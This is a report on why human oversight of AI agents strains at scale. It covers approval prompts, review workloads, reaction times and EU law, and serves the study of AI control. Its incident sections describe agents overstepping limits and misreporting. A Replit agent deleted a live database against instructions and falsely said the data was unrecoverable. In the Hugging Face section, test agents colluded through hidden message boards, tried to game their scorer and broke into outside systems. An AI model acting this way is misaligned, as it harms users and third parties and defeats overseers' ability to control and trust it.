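# The limits of human oversight of AI agents at scale: volume, speed and attention

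## What human oversight of an AI agent involves

Human oversight of an AI agent means supervising it so that people can notice and deal with its failures. An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to act, for example by running code, sending messages or changing files. An agent's wrong action takes effect immediately, while a chatbot's wrong answer does little damage until somebody relies on it. Companies and lawmakers usually respond by giving a person the power to approve, stop or correct what the agent does. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a primer that draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, calls this a shallow picture of oversight, because a person's presence does not ensure the conditions they need to do the job. Scale makes the problem worse, because agents now take more actions, and take them faster, than people can check one by one.

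### One coding task

Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, a guide to the AI company's coding agent, gives a routine example in which a developer types "fix the failing tests". Tests are small programs that check whether other code behaves as intended. In a version for programmers, Anthropic follows the job turn by turn for a file called auth.ts, which, judging by its name, handles logins. The agent runs `npm test`, which starts the tests, and three fail. It opens auth.ts and the test file, then edits auth.ts and runs `npm test` again, and all three tests pass.

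That is an action chain, a sequence of actions towards a goal in which each action depends on earlier ones. The developer specified only the goal, and none of the five tool calls in the chain. Passi and Singh describe this as delegating discretion as well as action, since the agent also judges how to do the work. Larger jobs involve chains of dozens of actions.

In Claude Code's Manual mode, the agent stops before most actions that edit files or run commands and shows an approval prompt, a request for a person to allow or refuse that one action. The prompt for the test run, as Anthropic reproduces it, contains a short description, the command and a question about whether to proceed. The developer can answer no, yes, yes with no further prompts for commands of that form, or yes with a switch to automatic review.

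Reading files doesn't trigger a prompt, so the five calls produce three prompts: for the first test run, the edit and the second test run. If the developer chooses "don't ask again" at the first prompt, the third never appears, because Claude Code saves a rule that allows the same command for the rest of the session and in later sessions on the same project. The rule matches the text of the command, so it allows the second test run even though the edit has changed the code that the command runs.

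At the end, the developer has an edited file, passing tests and a log of every message, tool call and result. A person still has to judge whether the edit repaired the login code or only satisfied the tests.

### Approval, watching and audit

A person can enter this chain at three points. With a human in the loop, the agent waits for a person to approve or reject an action before taking it, as it did with the edit to auth.ts. With a human on the loop, the agent acts without waiting, but the developer follows its output and can press the Escape key to cancel the tool call under way. In an audit, somebody reads the log or compares the old and new versions of the file after the agent has acted.

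Claude Code's settings determine which of these positions the developer takes. Manual mode relies on the developer's approval. For developers who would rather review changes afterwards, Anthropic recommends a mode that accepts file edits automatically. Recent versions start interactive sessions in auto mode by default. In this mode, a second AI model reviews actions in the developer's place, and the developer becomes a watcher or an auditor unless they change the setting.

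Passi and Singh divide oversight a little differently. They count approval checkpoints as part of real-time monitoring and add steering, the instructions and limits that a user sets before the agent starts. Steering narrows what can go wrong, but somebody still has to find out what the agent did within those limits.

Each form of oversight requires information about what the agent is doing, time to take it in, competence to judge it, and authority to refuse or stop it. Different forms need these in quite different proportions.

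Approval prompts often give the developer too little information. The prompt shows the next action, but the developer has to remember or look up where it fits in the chain, and can't tell from the words `npm test` what the tests will do. Time is less of a problem because the agent waits for an answer, although the work stops in the meantime. The developer also needs enough competence to recognise a harmful command in its technical form, and enough authority to refuse it. A "No" button doesn't guarantee that authority, since an employee whose manager counts finished tasks may hesitate to use it.

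Watching puts the person under more time pressure, because the agent sets the pace. The person has to interpret plans and outputs while they are still changing, and anticipate where the agent's steps will lead. Passi and Singh point out that a pause button doesn't help a user who cannot tell what the agent has done or when to pause it. The person also needs standing permission to interrupt, even if doing so spoils an hour of work over a false alarm.

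An audit removes the time pressure but can require a lot of reading. Passi and Singh cite a study of Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents, in which the agents exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to answer one question about the birthplaces of American presidents. The auditor also needs to understand the task. In a biology laboratory, researchers asked an agent to compare the speed of fruit flies with a light on and off, averaging over all the flies. The agent used a single fly instead, and by chance that fly's speeds were so close to the average that the result passed the laboratory's check. The researchers found the error only when they reviewed the agent's procedure, and recognizing it required knowing how to do such an analysis.

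An auditor also needs the authority to have work redone or reversed, but reversal has technical limits. Claude Code takes a snapshot of each file before the agent edits it, so a developer can restore the earlier version. These snapshots cannot reverse actions on remote systems such as databases or live deployments.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

In all three forms a reviewer sorts actions into those to accept and those to stop or flag, and can go wrong in two directions. Suppose that an agent takes 1,000 actions and 10 of them are dangerous. The base rate, the share of all items that are dangerous or faulty, is then 1%. An imaginary reviewer might sort them like this:

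| | Reviewer refuses | Reviewer allows | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 8 (hits) | 2 (misses) | 10 |
| Harmless | 22 (false alarms) | 968 | 990 |
| Total | 30 | 970 | 1,000 |

A hit is a dangerous action that the reviewer catches, and a miss is one that the reviewer lets through. A false alarm is a harmless action that the reviewer refuses. The hit rate is the share of dangerous actions that the reviewer catches, here 8 out of 10, or 80%. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless actions that the reviewer refuses, here 22 out of 990, or about 2.2%. False alarms outnumber hits by almost three to one despite this low rate, because harmless actions are 99 times as common as dangerous ones.

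Accuracy and approval rate are useless measures of oversight when dangerous actions are rare. If 10 actions in 1,000 are dangerous, a reviewer who allowed everything would be right about 990 and catch nothing. The reviewer in the table approves 97% of actions, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve the same share of prompts. Somebody who refused 30 of the 1,000 actions at random would also approve 97%, but would catch on average only 0.3 of the 10 dangerous ones. To tell the last two reviewers apart, one has to know which actions were dangerous and count how many each one refused.

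The same arithmetic applies to an audit, except that an audit finds a failure after the agent has acted. It is then too late to prevent that failure, but the finding may still lead to a repair or prevent the next one.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, makes several of these needs legal duties. Article 14 covers human oversight of high-risk systems, which include systems used in eight listed areas, such as education and the administration of justice, and safety components of certain regulated products. Providers, the companies that develop such systems or put them on the market under their name, must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight measures must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use", according to the text consolidated to 27 July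 2026 on the European Commission's *Article 14* page.

Paragraph 4 requires the provider to enable overseers to understand the system's capacities and limitations, monitor its operation for anomalies and interpret its output correctly. Overseers must also be able to decide against using the system, to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to interrupt it with a stop button or similar means that brings it to a halt in a safe state. Finally, they must be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation even when other evidence contradicts it. This last requirement is modest, since a person can know about the bias and still give in to it.

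Article 14 does not require a person to approve each output of every high-risk system, and all of paragraph 4 applies "as appropriate and proportionate". The article requires a check on individual results only in paragraph 5, which covers remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance. The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, may not act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately verified it. This rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. Paragraph 5 imposes the double check "in addition" to the general measures, which suggests that those measures do not already include a check on every result. On this reading, monitoring and selective review can satisfy the article as long as they are effective and somebody can still stop the system.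 An approval prompt that people click through without reading would probably not meet that standard.

The high-risk rules do not bind anyone yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. According to the Council of the EU's press release on the law's adoption, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), they will now apply to stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027 and to systems embedded in products from 2 August 2028. The European Commission names employment, education and critical infrastructure among the areas covered by the earlier date, and lifts and toys as products covered by the later one.

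In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) doubt whether the article will suit agents by then. They argue that paragraph 4 assumes overseers can make sense of a system's behaviour in real time and that somebody can halt or reverse its actions. Agents that work at superhuman speed, sometimes alongside other agents, put the first assumption in question. As for the second, a kill switch that shuts a system down upon certain events works only if its designers could specify those events in advance, and a rollback works only if there is a safe earlier state to go back to. Claude Code's snapshots, for example, cover the file but not the database. A stop button operated by a person doesn't require anyone to specify the events in advance, but the person has to notice them.

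Gardhouse and colleagues also find a gap in deployers' obligations. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to monitor the system according to the provider's instructions. It does not clearly require them to implement the oversight measures the provider specifies. Most agents count as AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk, and an agent that repairs tests in an ordinary software project would most likely fall outside Article 14.

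Their criticism is strongest for agents whose actions are quick and irreversible. For slower work, the words "appropriate and proportionate" allow a provider to choose measures that fit the agent, such as holding back the few irreversible actions.

### How much an approval is worth

A legal duty to keep a person involved reveals little about what that involvement achieves. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng and colleagues (2025) sort agents into five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. An operator directs the work and calls on the agent for help. The agent turns to an approver only when it meets an obstacle it cannot resolve alone, such as a missing password, or when a consequential action needs the user's consent. An observer can only read the activity logs and use an emergency off-switch. Feng and colleagues treat the level as a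 design decision, so developers can build an agent with the same model and tools to work at any of the five.

Feng and colleagues argue that an agent that needs approval can be about as risky as one that does not. Their example comes from the safety frameworks of AI companies, some of which set risk thresholds by whether an agent can complete a certain task, such as earning money, autonomously. An agent that earns money unaided would cross such a threshold, while one that gets stuck waiting for a user might not. But if the second agent needs only a simple approval from the user to finish the task, the two pose similar risks.

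The example includes no measurements, and its conclusion depends on what the approver does. An approver who performs like the reviewer in the table stops eight out of ten dangerous actions, which makes the agent that has to ask much safer than the other. If the approver's hit rate is near zero, requiring approval adds little except delay. Feng and colleagues list "meaningless rubber stamping" among the unsolved problems of this level. Another is that a misaligned agent, one whose objective runs contrary to its user's, could gradually persuade an inattentive user to approve risky actions. They also doubt that an agent can reliably tell which actions are consequential enough to need approval, which matters because an approver can refuse only the actions the agent submits.

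Volume, speed and attention limit how much a person can catch in any of these roles. Three prompts for one repaired file are manageable, but a developer may have several agents running at once, each taking dozens of actions. A person who watches instead of approving can prevent harm only within the intervention window, the time between the first visible sign of a harmful course and the moment when nobody can undo the harm. Even with few items and plenty of time, the reviewer has to keep looking closely when 99 out of 100 actions are harmless, as in the table.

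## Volume: how many actions people can review

A conventional program follows instructions written in advance, so a reviewer can check the code once and a company can then run it a million times. An agent works out its steps as it runs. In *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, Foster (2026) regards this as the main difference between agents and earlier software, because designers no longer have to list the possible behaviours beforehand. A reviewer who approved an agent's actions yesterday has therefore checked very little of what it will do today, and the checking grows with the number of actions.

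### The staffing formula

Two quantities determine how many people it takes to check every action:

reviewers needed at once = actions per minute × minutes per review

Suppose a company's agents together take 60 actions a minute and each action takes half a minute to check. One person can check two actions a minute, so 30 people have to work at the same time. With 29, the backlog grows by two actions a minute, or 120 an hour, for as long as the agents keep running.

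In August 2026, Anthropic had roughly 30,000 agents busy with research and engineering at any given moment on the main platform it uses internally, according to figures that the company disclosed in September and CNA reported in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next*. If each agent took one action a minute and a person needed ten seconds to check it (both figures are assumptions and don't come from Anthropic), 5,000 people would have to work without pause to check all 30,000 actions a minute. Keeping that many reviewers working around the clock would take 21,000 employees on 40-hour weeks, even before breaks and holidays. Anthropic has a little over 3,500 employees in total, according to Inc. Russia.

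The result depends heavily on both assumptions. For 30,000 agents, the formula gives these numbers of people checking at once:

| Actions per agent | 2 seconds per check | 10 seconds per check | 1 minute per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| One every ten minutes | 100 | 500 | 3,000 |
| One a minute | 1,000 | 5,000 | 30,000 |
| Six a minute | 6,000 | 30,000 | 180,000 |

One action a minute per agent is probably not far off. CNA reports more than a billion agent decisions in August, or at least 22,400 a minute. If the same 30,000 agents made all of them, each made about three every four minutes. Ten seconds is harder to defend as a review time, because a reviewer can read a short command in that time but can't open the script it runs.

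Many actions may need no human check. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, built a prototype that automatically approved the routine 90% of an agent's actions and sent sensitive ones to a person, according to Vorwerck's *Running auto mode in production* (2026), an article on the Claude product blog. The same filter would reduce the 5,000 reviewers to 500. But sensitive actions take longer to judge, and at a minute each they would require 3,000 reviewers. Anthropic sends people a far smaller share of actions on its own platform. An automated monitor screens every action, and a second system looks for problems afterwards and passes about 50 cases a week to people, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. That is roughly one case for every 4.5 million decisions.

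### How fast people can read code

The best evidence on realistic review times comes from software, where researchers can count the defects that a reader found and those that turned up later. In *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, Kemerer and Paulk (2009) analysed two sets of programs, one of 371 and one of 246, whose developers had recorded and reviewed their own work. Review speed affected the share of defects that developers removed, even after the analysis accounted for their ability. Developers who reviewed 200 lines an hour or less found more than half of the defects in their code, but still missed many.

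At two hundred lines an hour, a reviewer spends 18 seconds on each line, so a ten-second check would cover about half a line. This rate is only a rough guide to reviewing agents, because these developers were reading programs they had written themselves, while someone reading an agent's code first has to work out what it is for. But some actions, such as a one-line command to list the files in a folder, can be checked in less than 18 seconds.

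### A company that doubled its output

On most software teams, a developer submits proposed code changes as a pull request, and a colleague normally reviews it before anyone merges it into the shared code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines what happened to this routine at a mid-sized business-software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within twelve months. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

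Monthly pull requests per active developer rose to 2.09 times their early-2025 level. By the end of the period, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored. More people were also submitting pull requests, so the total volume rose 3.1-fold. The number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold, so each had about twice as many pull requests to handle.

| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
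| Monthly pull requests per active developer | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a comment written by a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

People did more reviewing in total, which these percentages don't show. For every 100 pull requests before the change, reviewers commented on about 39. By the end, there were 310 pull requests for every original 100, and reviewers commented on about 65 of them. The number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment. If reviewers had read twice as much code with the same care, they would probably have commented on more of it, although a reviewer may also approve without comment after reading carefully and finding no problems.

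Developers changed an average of 5,246 lines of code each per month before the mandate and 12,505 in April 2026. At 200 lines an hour, reading one developer's monthly output would take about 26 hours at the earlier rate and 63 hours at the later one, which is about two fifths of a 160-hour working month. These are probably overestimates, since some changed lines are deletions or generated files that nobody needs to read closely.

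Reviews also became slower. AI-authored pull requests took about 20% longer from first human review to merge than others by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for size. Among pull requests that received a human comment, the slowest tenth took at least 63 hours from first commit to merge before the surge, 114 hours at the peak and around 73 hours in 2026. Times across all the company's pull requests recovered sooner because more of them bypassed this kind of review.

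He and colleagues found no sudden fall in quality. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes declined slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-authored change with a bug fix than with a new feature. The researchers described the merge rate as "essentially flat", although it fell from 91% to 85%. The merge rate is also a weak measure of quality when reviewers approve more changes with little scrutiny. The other measures miss defects that nobody has noticed yet, and people who read less code will notice fewer. It is still possible that the lost reviews were catching few faults, or that the automated reviewers caught the same ones. The results come from a single company with unlimited budgets for AI tools.

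Wider surveys suggest that human review has declined most among people who submit the most AI-written code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI, the same share as in early 2024. The rate for AI-assisted pull requests was typically 8.1 percentage points lower, but this gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific people accounted for it. Among "fleet operators", people who run many agents, the review rate fell from about 50% to below 30%. It fell only to 40% in a fixed group of active projects, so part of the larger decline came from changes in which projects were active.

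Evidence from open-source projects is mixed. *On Autopilot?* (2026) finds that most pull requests by a person working with AI closed without explicit review, and that those from people with little ownership of the code passed faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members. However, *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) finds that pull requests from four of the five agents it examines drew more comments on average than human ones, even though they merged faster. He et al. likewise counted about 9% more human comments on AI-authored pull requests than on comparable ones. Reviewers can therefore examine individual pieces of AI-written code more closely while the share of code that anyone reviews falls. The extra comments may also mean that the AI-written code had more problems.

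### How many agents one person can supervise

Review demand can also be worked out from the supervisor's side. A person in charge of several agents can attend to some while the others work. Olsen and Goodrich developed the idea for robots in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (2003). They called the number that one person can control the fan-out:

fan-out = unattended time ÷ interaction time + 1

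The unattended time is how long a robot can work usefully before it needs a person, and the interaction time is how long the person then spends on it. If an agent runs for nine minutes and then needs one minute of attention, its supervisor can attend to nine others while it runs, for a fan-out of ten. If the agent asks for permission after every minute of work and each answer still takes a minute, the fan-out drops to two.

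Vorwerck reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in Claude Code's auto mode than under the previous default. If unattended time rose from one minute to nine, the fan-out would rise from two agents to ten. The person would then have five times as many agents to keep track of, but would be no faster at understanding what each one is doing.

Ten is also a theoretical maximum, because it assumes that the agents need help in strict rotation and that the person never rests. In practice, several agents will need help at once. If the times vary randomly around the same averages, the standard queueing model for machines that share one repairer gives a mean wait of about two minutes for each minute of help, so an agent that needs help stops for about three minutes on average.

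Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, add waiting time to interaction time in the formula. With a two-minute wait, the operator in the example can handle four agents instead of ten (9 ÷ (1 + 2) + 1 = 4). In their simulation of one operator controlling several drones, waiting reduced predicted capacity by up to 67%. Most of the waiting occurred because the operator had lost track of the situation. Even in a highly automated version where the operator handled only exceptions, these lapses reduced predicted capacity by 36%.

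*Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles* (Cummings and Guerlain, 2007) describes an earlier experiment in which people reached such a limit. Forty-two US Navy personnel redirected simulated missiles in flight, with 8, 12 or 16 under their control. Their performance and awareness of the situation deteriorated significantly with 16. Cummings and Guerlain suggest that performance starts to suffer once an operator is busy about 70% of the time. By that rule, the supervisor in the example should take on seven agents.

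Seven agents may still be too many for software work. The missiles in the experiment were alike and called for the same kind of decision, while a developer may have to recall a different project each time an agent stops. The engineer at Nuro runs three or four sessions in parallel and checks in when he needs to, though he is only one user in a company's promotional article.

*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, the company's interactive agents worked six hours for every hour employees worked. Even for non-technical staff, reading everything their agents produced would take half the working week. Employees responded with "meta-work", such as building tools that show them what their agents are doing. According to Inc. Russia, meta-work rose from 10% to 22% of interactive sessions. Such tools can cut the time a person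 spends on each agent, as long as their summaries include what the person needs to know.

### Why a busy reviewer becomes a bottleneck

A company that hires exactly as many reviewers as the staffing formula requires will still have long queues. The formula uses averages, but requests arrive in bunches, some take much longer than others, and reviewers cannot use idle time to work on requests that have not arrived yet.

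The simplest model of this has one reviewer, who takes items in order of arrival. Items arrive at random, and review times vary at random (technically, both the gaps between arrivals and the review times follow exponential distributions). Let ρ, the Greek letter rho, be the share of time that the reviewer is busy. The probability that *n* items are already with the reviewer is (1 − ρ)ρⁿ, which gives an average of ρ/(1 − ρ) items. A new item has to wait for all of them, and each takes one average review time, so:

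mean wait = ρ/(1 − ρ) review times

When a reviewer is busy 50% of the time, an item waits on average for as long as one review takes. The average wait rises to 4 review times when the reviewer is busy 80% of the time, 9 at 90% and 19 at 95%. If reviews average 20 minutes, a pull request sent to a reviewer who is busy 90% of the time waits about three hours before the reviewer opens it. Waits would be half as long if every review took the same time, but they would still rise steeply as the reviewer's time filled up.

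At 100% there is no stable average, because the queue keeps growing. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, includes oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the failures of systems with many agents. Oversight saturates in this sense when agents produce more than people can check. The surplus then has to wait or go through unchecked. An agent that stops at every approval prompt adds no new requests while it waits, but agents that act without waiting can keep adding actions to check.

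A reviewer can greatly shorten the queue by spending less time on each item. If the reviewer who is busy 90% of the time cuts each review from 20 minutes to 10, they will be busy only 45% of the time, and the average wait will drop from three hours to about eight minutes. The team will notice that improvement the same day. If the quicker reviews let through more faults, nobody may find out for months, and by then it will be hard to trace a fault to one hurried approval.

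Waiting for people also takes up a larger share of the total time when the rest of the work gets faster. The Decoder, in its account of an Anthropic essay on AI development, reports that human code review has already become the bottleneck at the company and connects this with Amdahl's law, which says that the parts of a job that are not sped up limit how much faster the whole job can get. If a change takes eight hours to write and two to review, an agent that writes it instantly makes the whole job five times faster. Any further gain has to come from shortening the review. According to Inc. Russia, agents at Anthropic spend 80% of the time in Claude sessions waiting for a person to respond, so a manager who wants more from them would probably try to reduce that wait first.

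People are tempted to click yes on approval prompts. In describing the safeguards for Claude Duet, an agent that handles tasks in users' connected accounts while they are away, Anthropic wrote that "too many requests teach people to tap through them", according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic details what stops Claude Duet from going rogue* (2026). Duet therefore asks for approval only for certain actions, such as making payments, deleting information or sending potentially sensitive messages. It may not trade securities or move money between bank accounts even if the user approves. Anthropic intends to keep adjusting how often Duet asks.

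The other option is to turn approval prompts off altogether. Vorwerck writes that engineers at Nuro hated "babysitting" the prompts, but the company considered it too dangerous to skip permission checks entirely. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this account, since it sells auto mode as the solution. But the company that He and colleagues studied took a similar approach, sending pull requests through AI review and automatic approval from late in the study. In effect, it kept up by giving human reviewers less of the work.

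### Hiring more reviewers, or checking only finished work

Adding reviewers shortens waits, especially if they share one queue. If ten reviewers are each busy 90% of the time and any of them can take the next item, an item waits on average about two thirds of the time a review takes. If a single reviewer working alone is also busy 90% of the time, the average wait is nine times as long as a review. A company with long queues may therefore gain more from sharing work across teams than from hiring a few more people, provided that everyone in the pool is competent to judge every item.

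A company that doubles its agents needs twice as many reviewers to check the same share of their actions equally well. It can start more agents as soon as it has the computing power, but reviewers have to learn the systems they are checking. In the study by He and colleagues, keeping the load per reviewer constant would have required 3.1 times as many reviewers, about twice as many as the company had by the end, and its developers also had their own work to do.

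Some failures can go unnoticed if each reviewer checks only one agent, however many reviewers there are. Reid and colleagues stress that problems can arise from interactions between agents even when one organisation controls them all. Ten agents form 45 pairs and a hundred form 4,950, so the number of possible interactions grows much faster than the number of agents. Most pairs may never exchange a message, but someone still has to identify the pairs that do.

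Checking only finished work can replace dozens of approval prompts with one pull request, but it doesn't necessarily take less time. If an agent takes 50 actions to produce a change, checking them at ten seconds each takes a little over eight minutes. The median pull request in April 2026 at the company that He and colleagues studied had 61 lines, which take 18 minutes to read at 200 lines an hour. The longer review is more useful, since the whole change is easier to judge than isolated commands. But the company's reviewers could not keep up even with pull requests, and Anthropic's non-technical staff could not easily spare half a week to read what their agents had produced.

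The finished work may also not show what the agent did to produce it. In the fruit-fly analysis that Passi and Singh describe, the result looked right and the mistake was visible only in the procedure. Similarly, a pull request can be faultless even if the agent deleted a database or sent a confidential file to the wrong person while working on it. One engineer at Gusto, a software company that Vorwerck also visited, uses auto mode for ordinary tasks but checks each action by hand when an agent works on live infrastructure, because waiting for the finished result would leave him no chance to stop a destructive command. He has time to do this because such sessions are a small part of his work.

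## Speed: whether a person can intervene in time

An agent that acts without waiting for approval puts its supervisor in a race. The supervisor can prevent harm only if:

time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to stop < intervention window

The time between the first sign of trouble and irreversible harm depends largely on how fast the agent acts. If the first sign appears ten actions before the damage, an agent that takes one action a minute leaves its supervisor ten minutes to intervene, and one that takes six a minute leaves 100 seconds. An approval prompt pauses the agent until the person responds, but it helps only if the person can recognise the harm from the one action shown.

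### Where the time goes

A supervisor who checks an agent every ten minutes will notice a sign of trouble five minutes late on average and ten minutes late at worst. An alarm can cut this delay to seconds if whoever set it up anticipated the problem and someone is there to receive the alert.

Experiments on automated driving give an idea of how long people take to intervene once alerted. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) had 26 drivers in a simulator take back control when the car asked them to, with no emergency. The median response took about 4.6 seconds when drivers had been monitoring the car and 6.1 seconds when they had been reading a magazine. The slowest took almost 26 seconds. In *Determinants of Take-over Time from Automated Driving*, Zhang and colleagues (2019) compared 129 studies and found that drivers took over faster in urgent situations,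 and more slowly if they had been holding a device or looking away from the road.

*Transition to Manual* (Merat and colleagues, 2014) found that drivers who had taken the wheel back from an automated system needed around 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again. Someone who pauses an agent within seconds may likewise need much longer before they can safely do anything else with it.

The driving figures don't transfer directly to agents. The car told the drivers when to act, so they didn't have to notice anything, and they could see most of what mattered by looking at the road. A developer can't see the state of an agent's work at a glance. Someone who has been following the agent knows what it has changed and which odd-looking steps have an innocent explanation. Anyone else has to work this out from the log, and the agent keeps adding to it:

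time to catch up = unread actions ÷ (actions read per minute − new actions per minute)

A person who reads six actions a minute needs 20 minutes to clear a backlog of 60 if the agent keeps taking three a minute. If the agent also takes six a minute, the person never catches up. Pausing the agent before investigating therefore makes sense, as long as the pause causes little disruption and no damage.

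In aviation, even a short delay can matter a great deal. After US Airways Flight 1549 lost thrust in both engines over New York in January 2009, the National Transportation Safety Board had pilots fly the same emergency in a simulator. When they turned towards an airport immediately, they landed successfully in about half of the attempts. An attempt that allowed 35 seconds to recognise the problem and choose a response ended in a crash.

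The captain of Air France Flight 447 was resting when the autopilot disconnected in June 2009. He returned to the cockpit about a minute and a half later, less than three minutes before the aircraft hit the Atlantic. According to the French accident investigators, the crew never recognised that the aircraft had stalled, meaning that its wings no longer produced enough lift. The crew included two co-pilots who had been in the cockpit throughout, so people can follow events from the start and still not understand them.

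### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital, an American stock-trading firm, lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes on 1 August 2012. A conventional program caused the loss, but the US Securities and Exchange Commission's October 2013 order against the firm describes in detail how people responded. Technicians had installed new trading code on seven of eight servers and left old code on the eighth. When the market opened at 9:30, the old code did not register that customers' orders had been filled, so it kept sending out more. It turned 212 customer orders into more than four million trades in 154 stocks.

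The first sign had appeared at about 8:01, 89 minutes before the market opened, when an internal system began sending emails that mentioned an error in the trading system. It sent 97 in total. Knight had not designed these emails as alarms, and staff did not generally read them when they arrived. Anyone who had read and understood one could have taken the faulty server out of service before it made any trades.

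Once the losses began, staff misunderstood the cause and removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. This activated the old code there too and made the losses worse. Knight had no written procedure for this kind of incident. A quick decision based on the wrong explanation can do more damage than a slower one, although here each minute of delay also cost money. A switch that halted all trading would have worked without a correct diagnosis.

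### A deleted database and a two-hour exposure

At Knight the harm accumulated over 45 minutes, but a single command can do all its damage at once, before a supervisor can react. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. According to his posts on X, the agent deleted the live database after he had told it to make no further changes. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies.

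The agent also reported that the data could not be restored. Lemkin restored it by returning to an earlier version of the database, but he would have lost it if he had relied on the agent's report. Replit's chief executive responded by announcing the automatic separation of development databases from those used by live applications, so that an agent working on one could not delete the other.

In March 2026, an internal agent at Meta exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours before anyone caught it, as Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) report in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*. Two hours is ample time for someone who knows about an exposure to end it. They mention the incident only briefly and don't say whether most of that time went to noticing the exposure, understanding it or stopping it. Cutting off access prevents further exposure, but it can't undo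 the exposure of data that someone has already read or copied.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can exploit security flaws in software. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to see what the models could do, but had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another.

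In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed the attack for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Roughly 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files through a service that OpenAI provided for installing software. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. Many had tasks they could not solve as intended, and aimed to trick the program that scored their answers. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that program worked.

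The following timeline combines these findings with OpenAI's technical report of August 2026.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people noticed and did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Left notes for one another and reached the internet without permission | An internal OpenAI team observed both kinds of behaviour |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator access to the software service | A monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and a message board, and on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
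| 4–7 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | Responders discovered the administrator access and rebuilt the service, which erased the messages. OpenAI then resumed the tests |
| 8–12 July | Set up a new message board, found login details for Hugging Face on 10 July and broke in on 11 July | No response from OpenAI |
| 13 July | Lost access to Hugging Face | Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents |
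| 16–17 July | Continued to attack OpenAI's own systems | Hugging Face disclosed the attack, and OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether it was affected |
| 19 July | Gained administrator control of a group of OpenAI research servers | A security alert led OpenAI to investigate |
| 20 July | | OpenAI found Hugging Face login details in files the agents had stored, contacted the company and realised that its own agents were probably behind the attack |

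People at OpenAI had noticed signs of trouble more than six weeks before the break-in. An internal team had seen agents communicating with each other in May, and the responders on 27 June had found the message board. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the leaders of the response on 5 July did not know about the board or what such communication might lead to. They treated the problem as a break-in to one service and repaired that service. About a day after the tests resumed, agents had a new way to communicate.

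The decision on 27 June, two weeks before the attack, left the run going. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) counts the episode among several warnings that OpenAI missed or did not act on. Since ExploitGym tests hacking skills, the responders may have considered signs of hacking normal, though OpenAI doesn't give their reasons.

The break-in went much faster. At about 04:40 UTC on Saturday 11 July, one agent found a way to read files on a Hugging Face server. Hundreds joined the attack around noon, and eventually more than 90% of the agents on the message board took part. According to an OpenAI talk summarised in Willison (2026), *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, the agents went from running code in one part of Hugging Face's systems to administrator control of several groups of servers in under 13 hours. A responder who understood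 the situation that morning could still have prevented much of the damage, but one who started reading the logs at noon probably could not have worked out what was happening in time.

AI-assisted detection first alerted Hugging Face's staff to the intrusion. The company has since improved its alerts so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Activity had already fallen sharply by the time the company locked out the remaining agents. A large share of the agents had stopped at about 01:30 on 12 July, probably because an external process ended their runs. Wijk and colleagues could not establish why. OpenAI had not stopped them because of the attack, since it learned of its agents' role eight days later.

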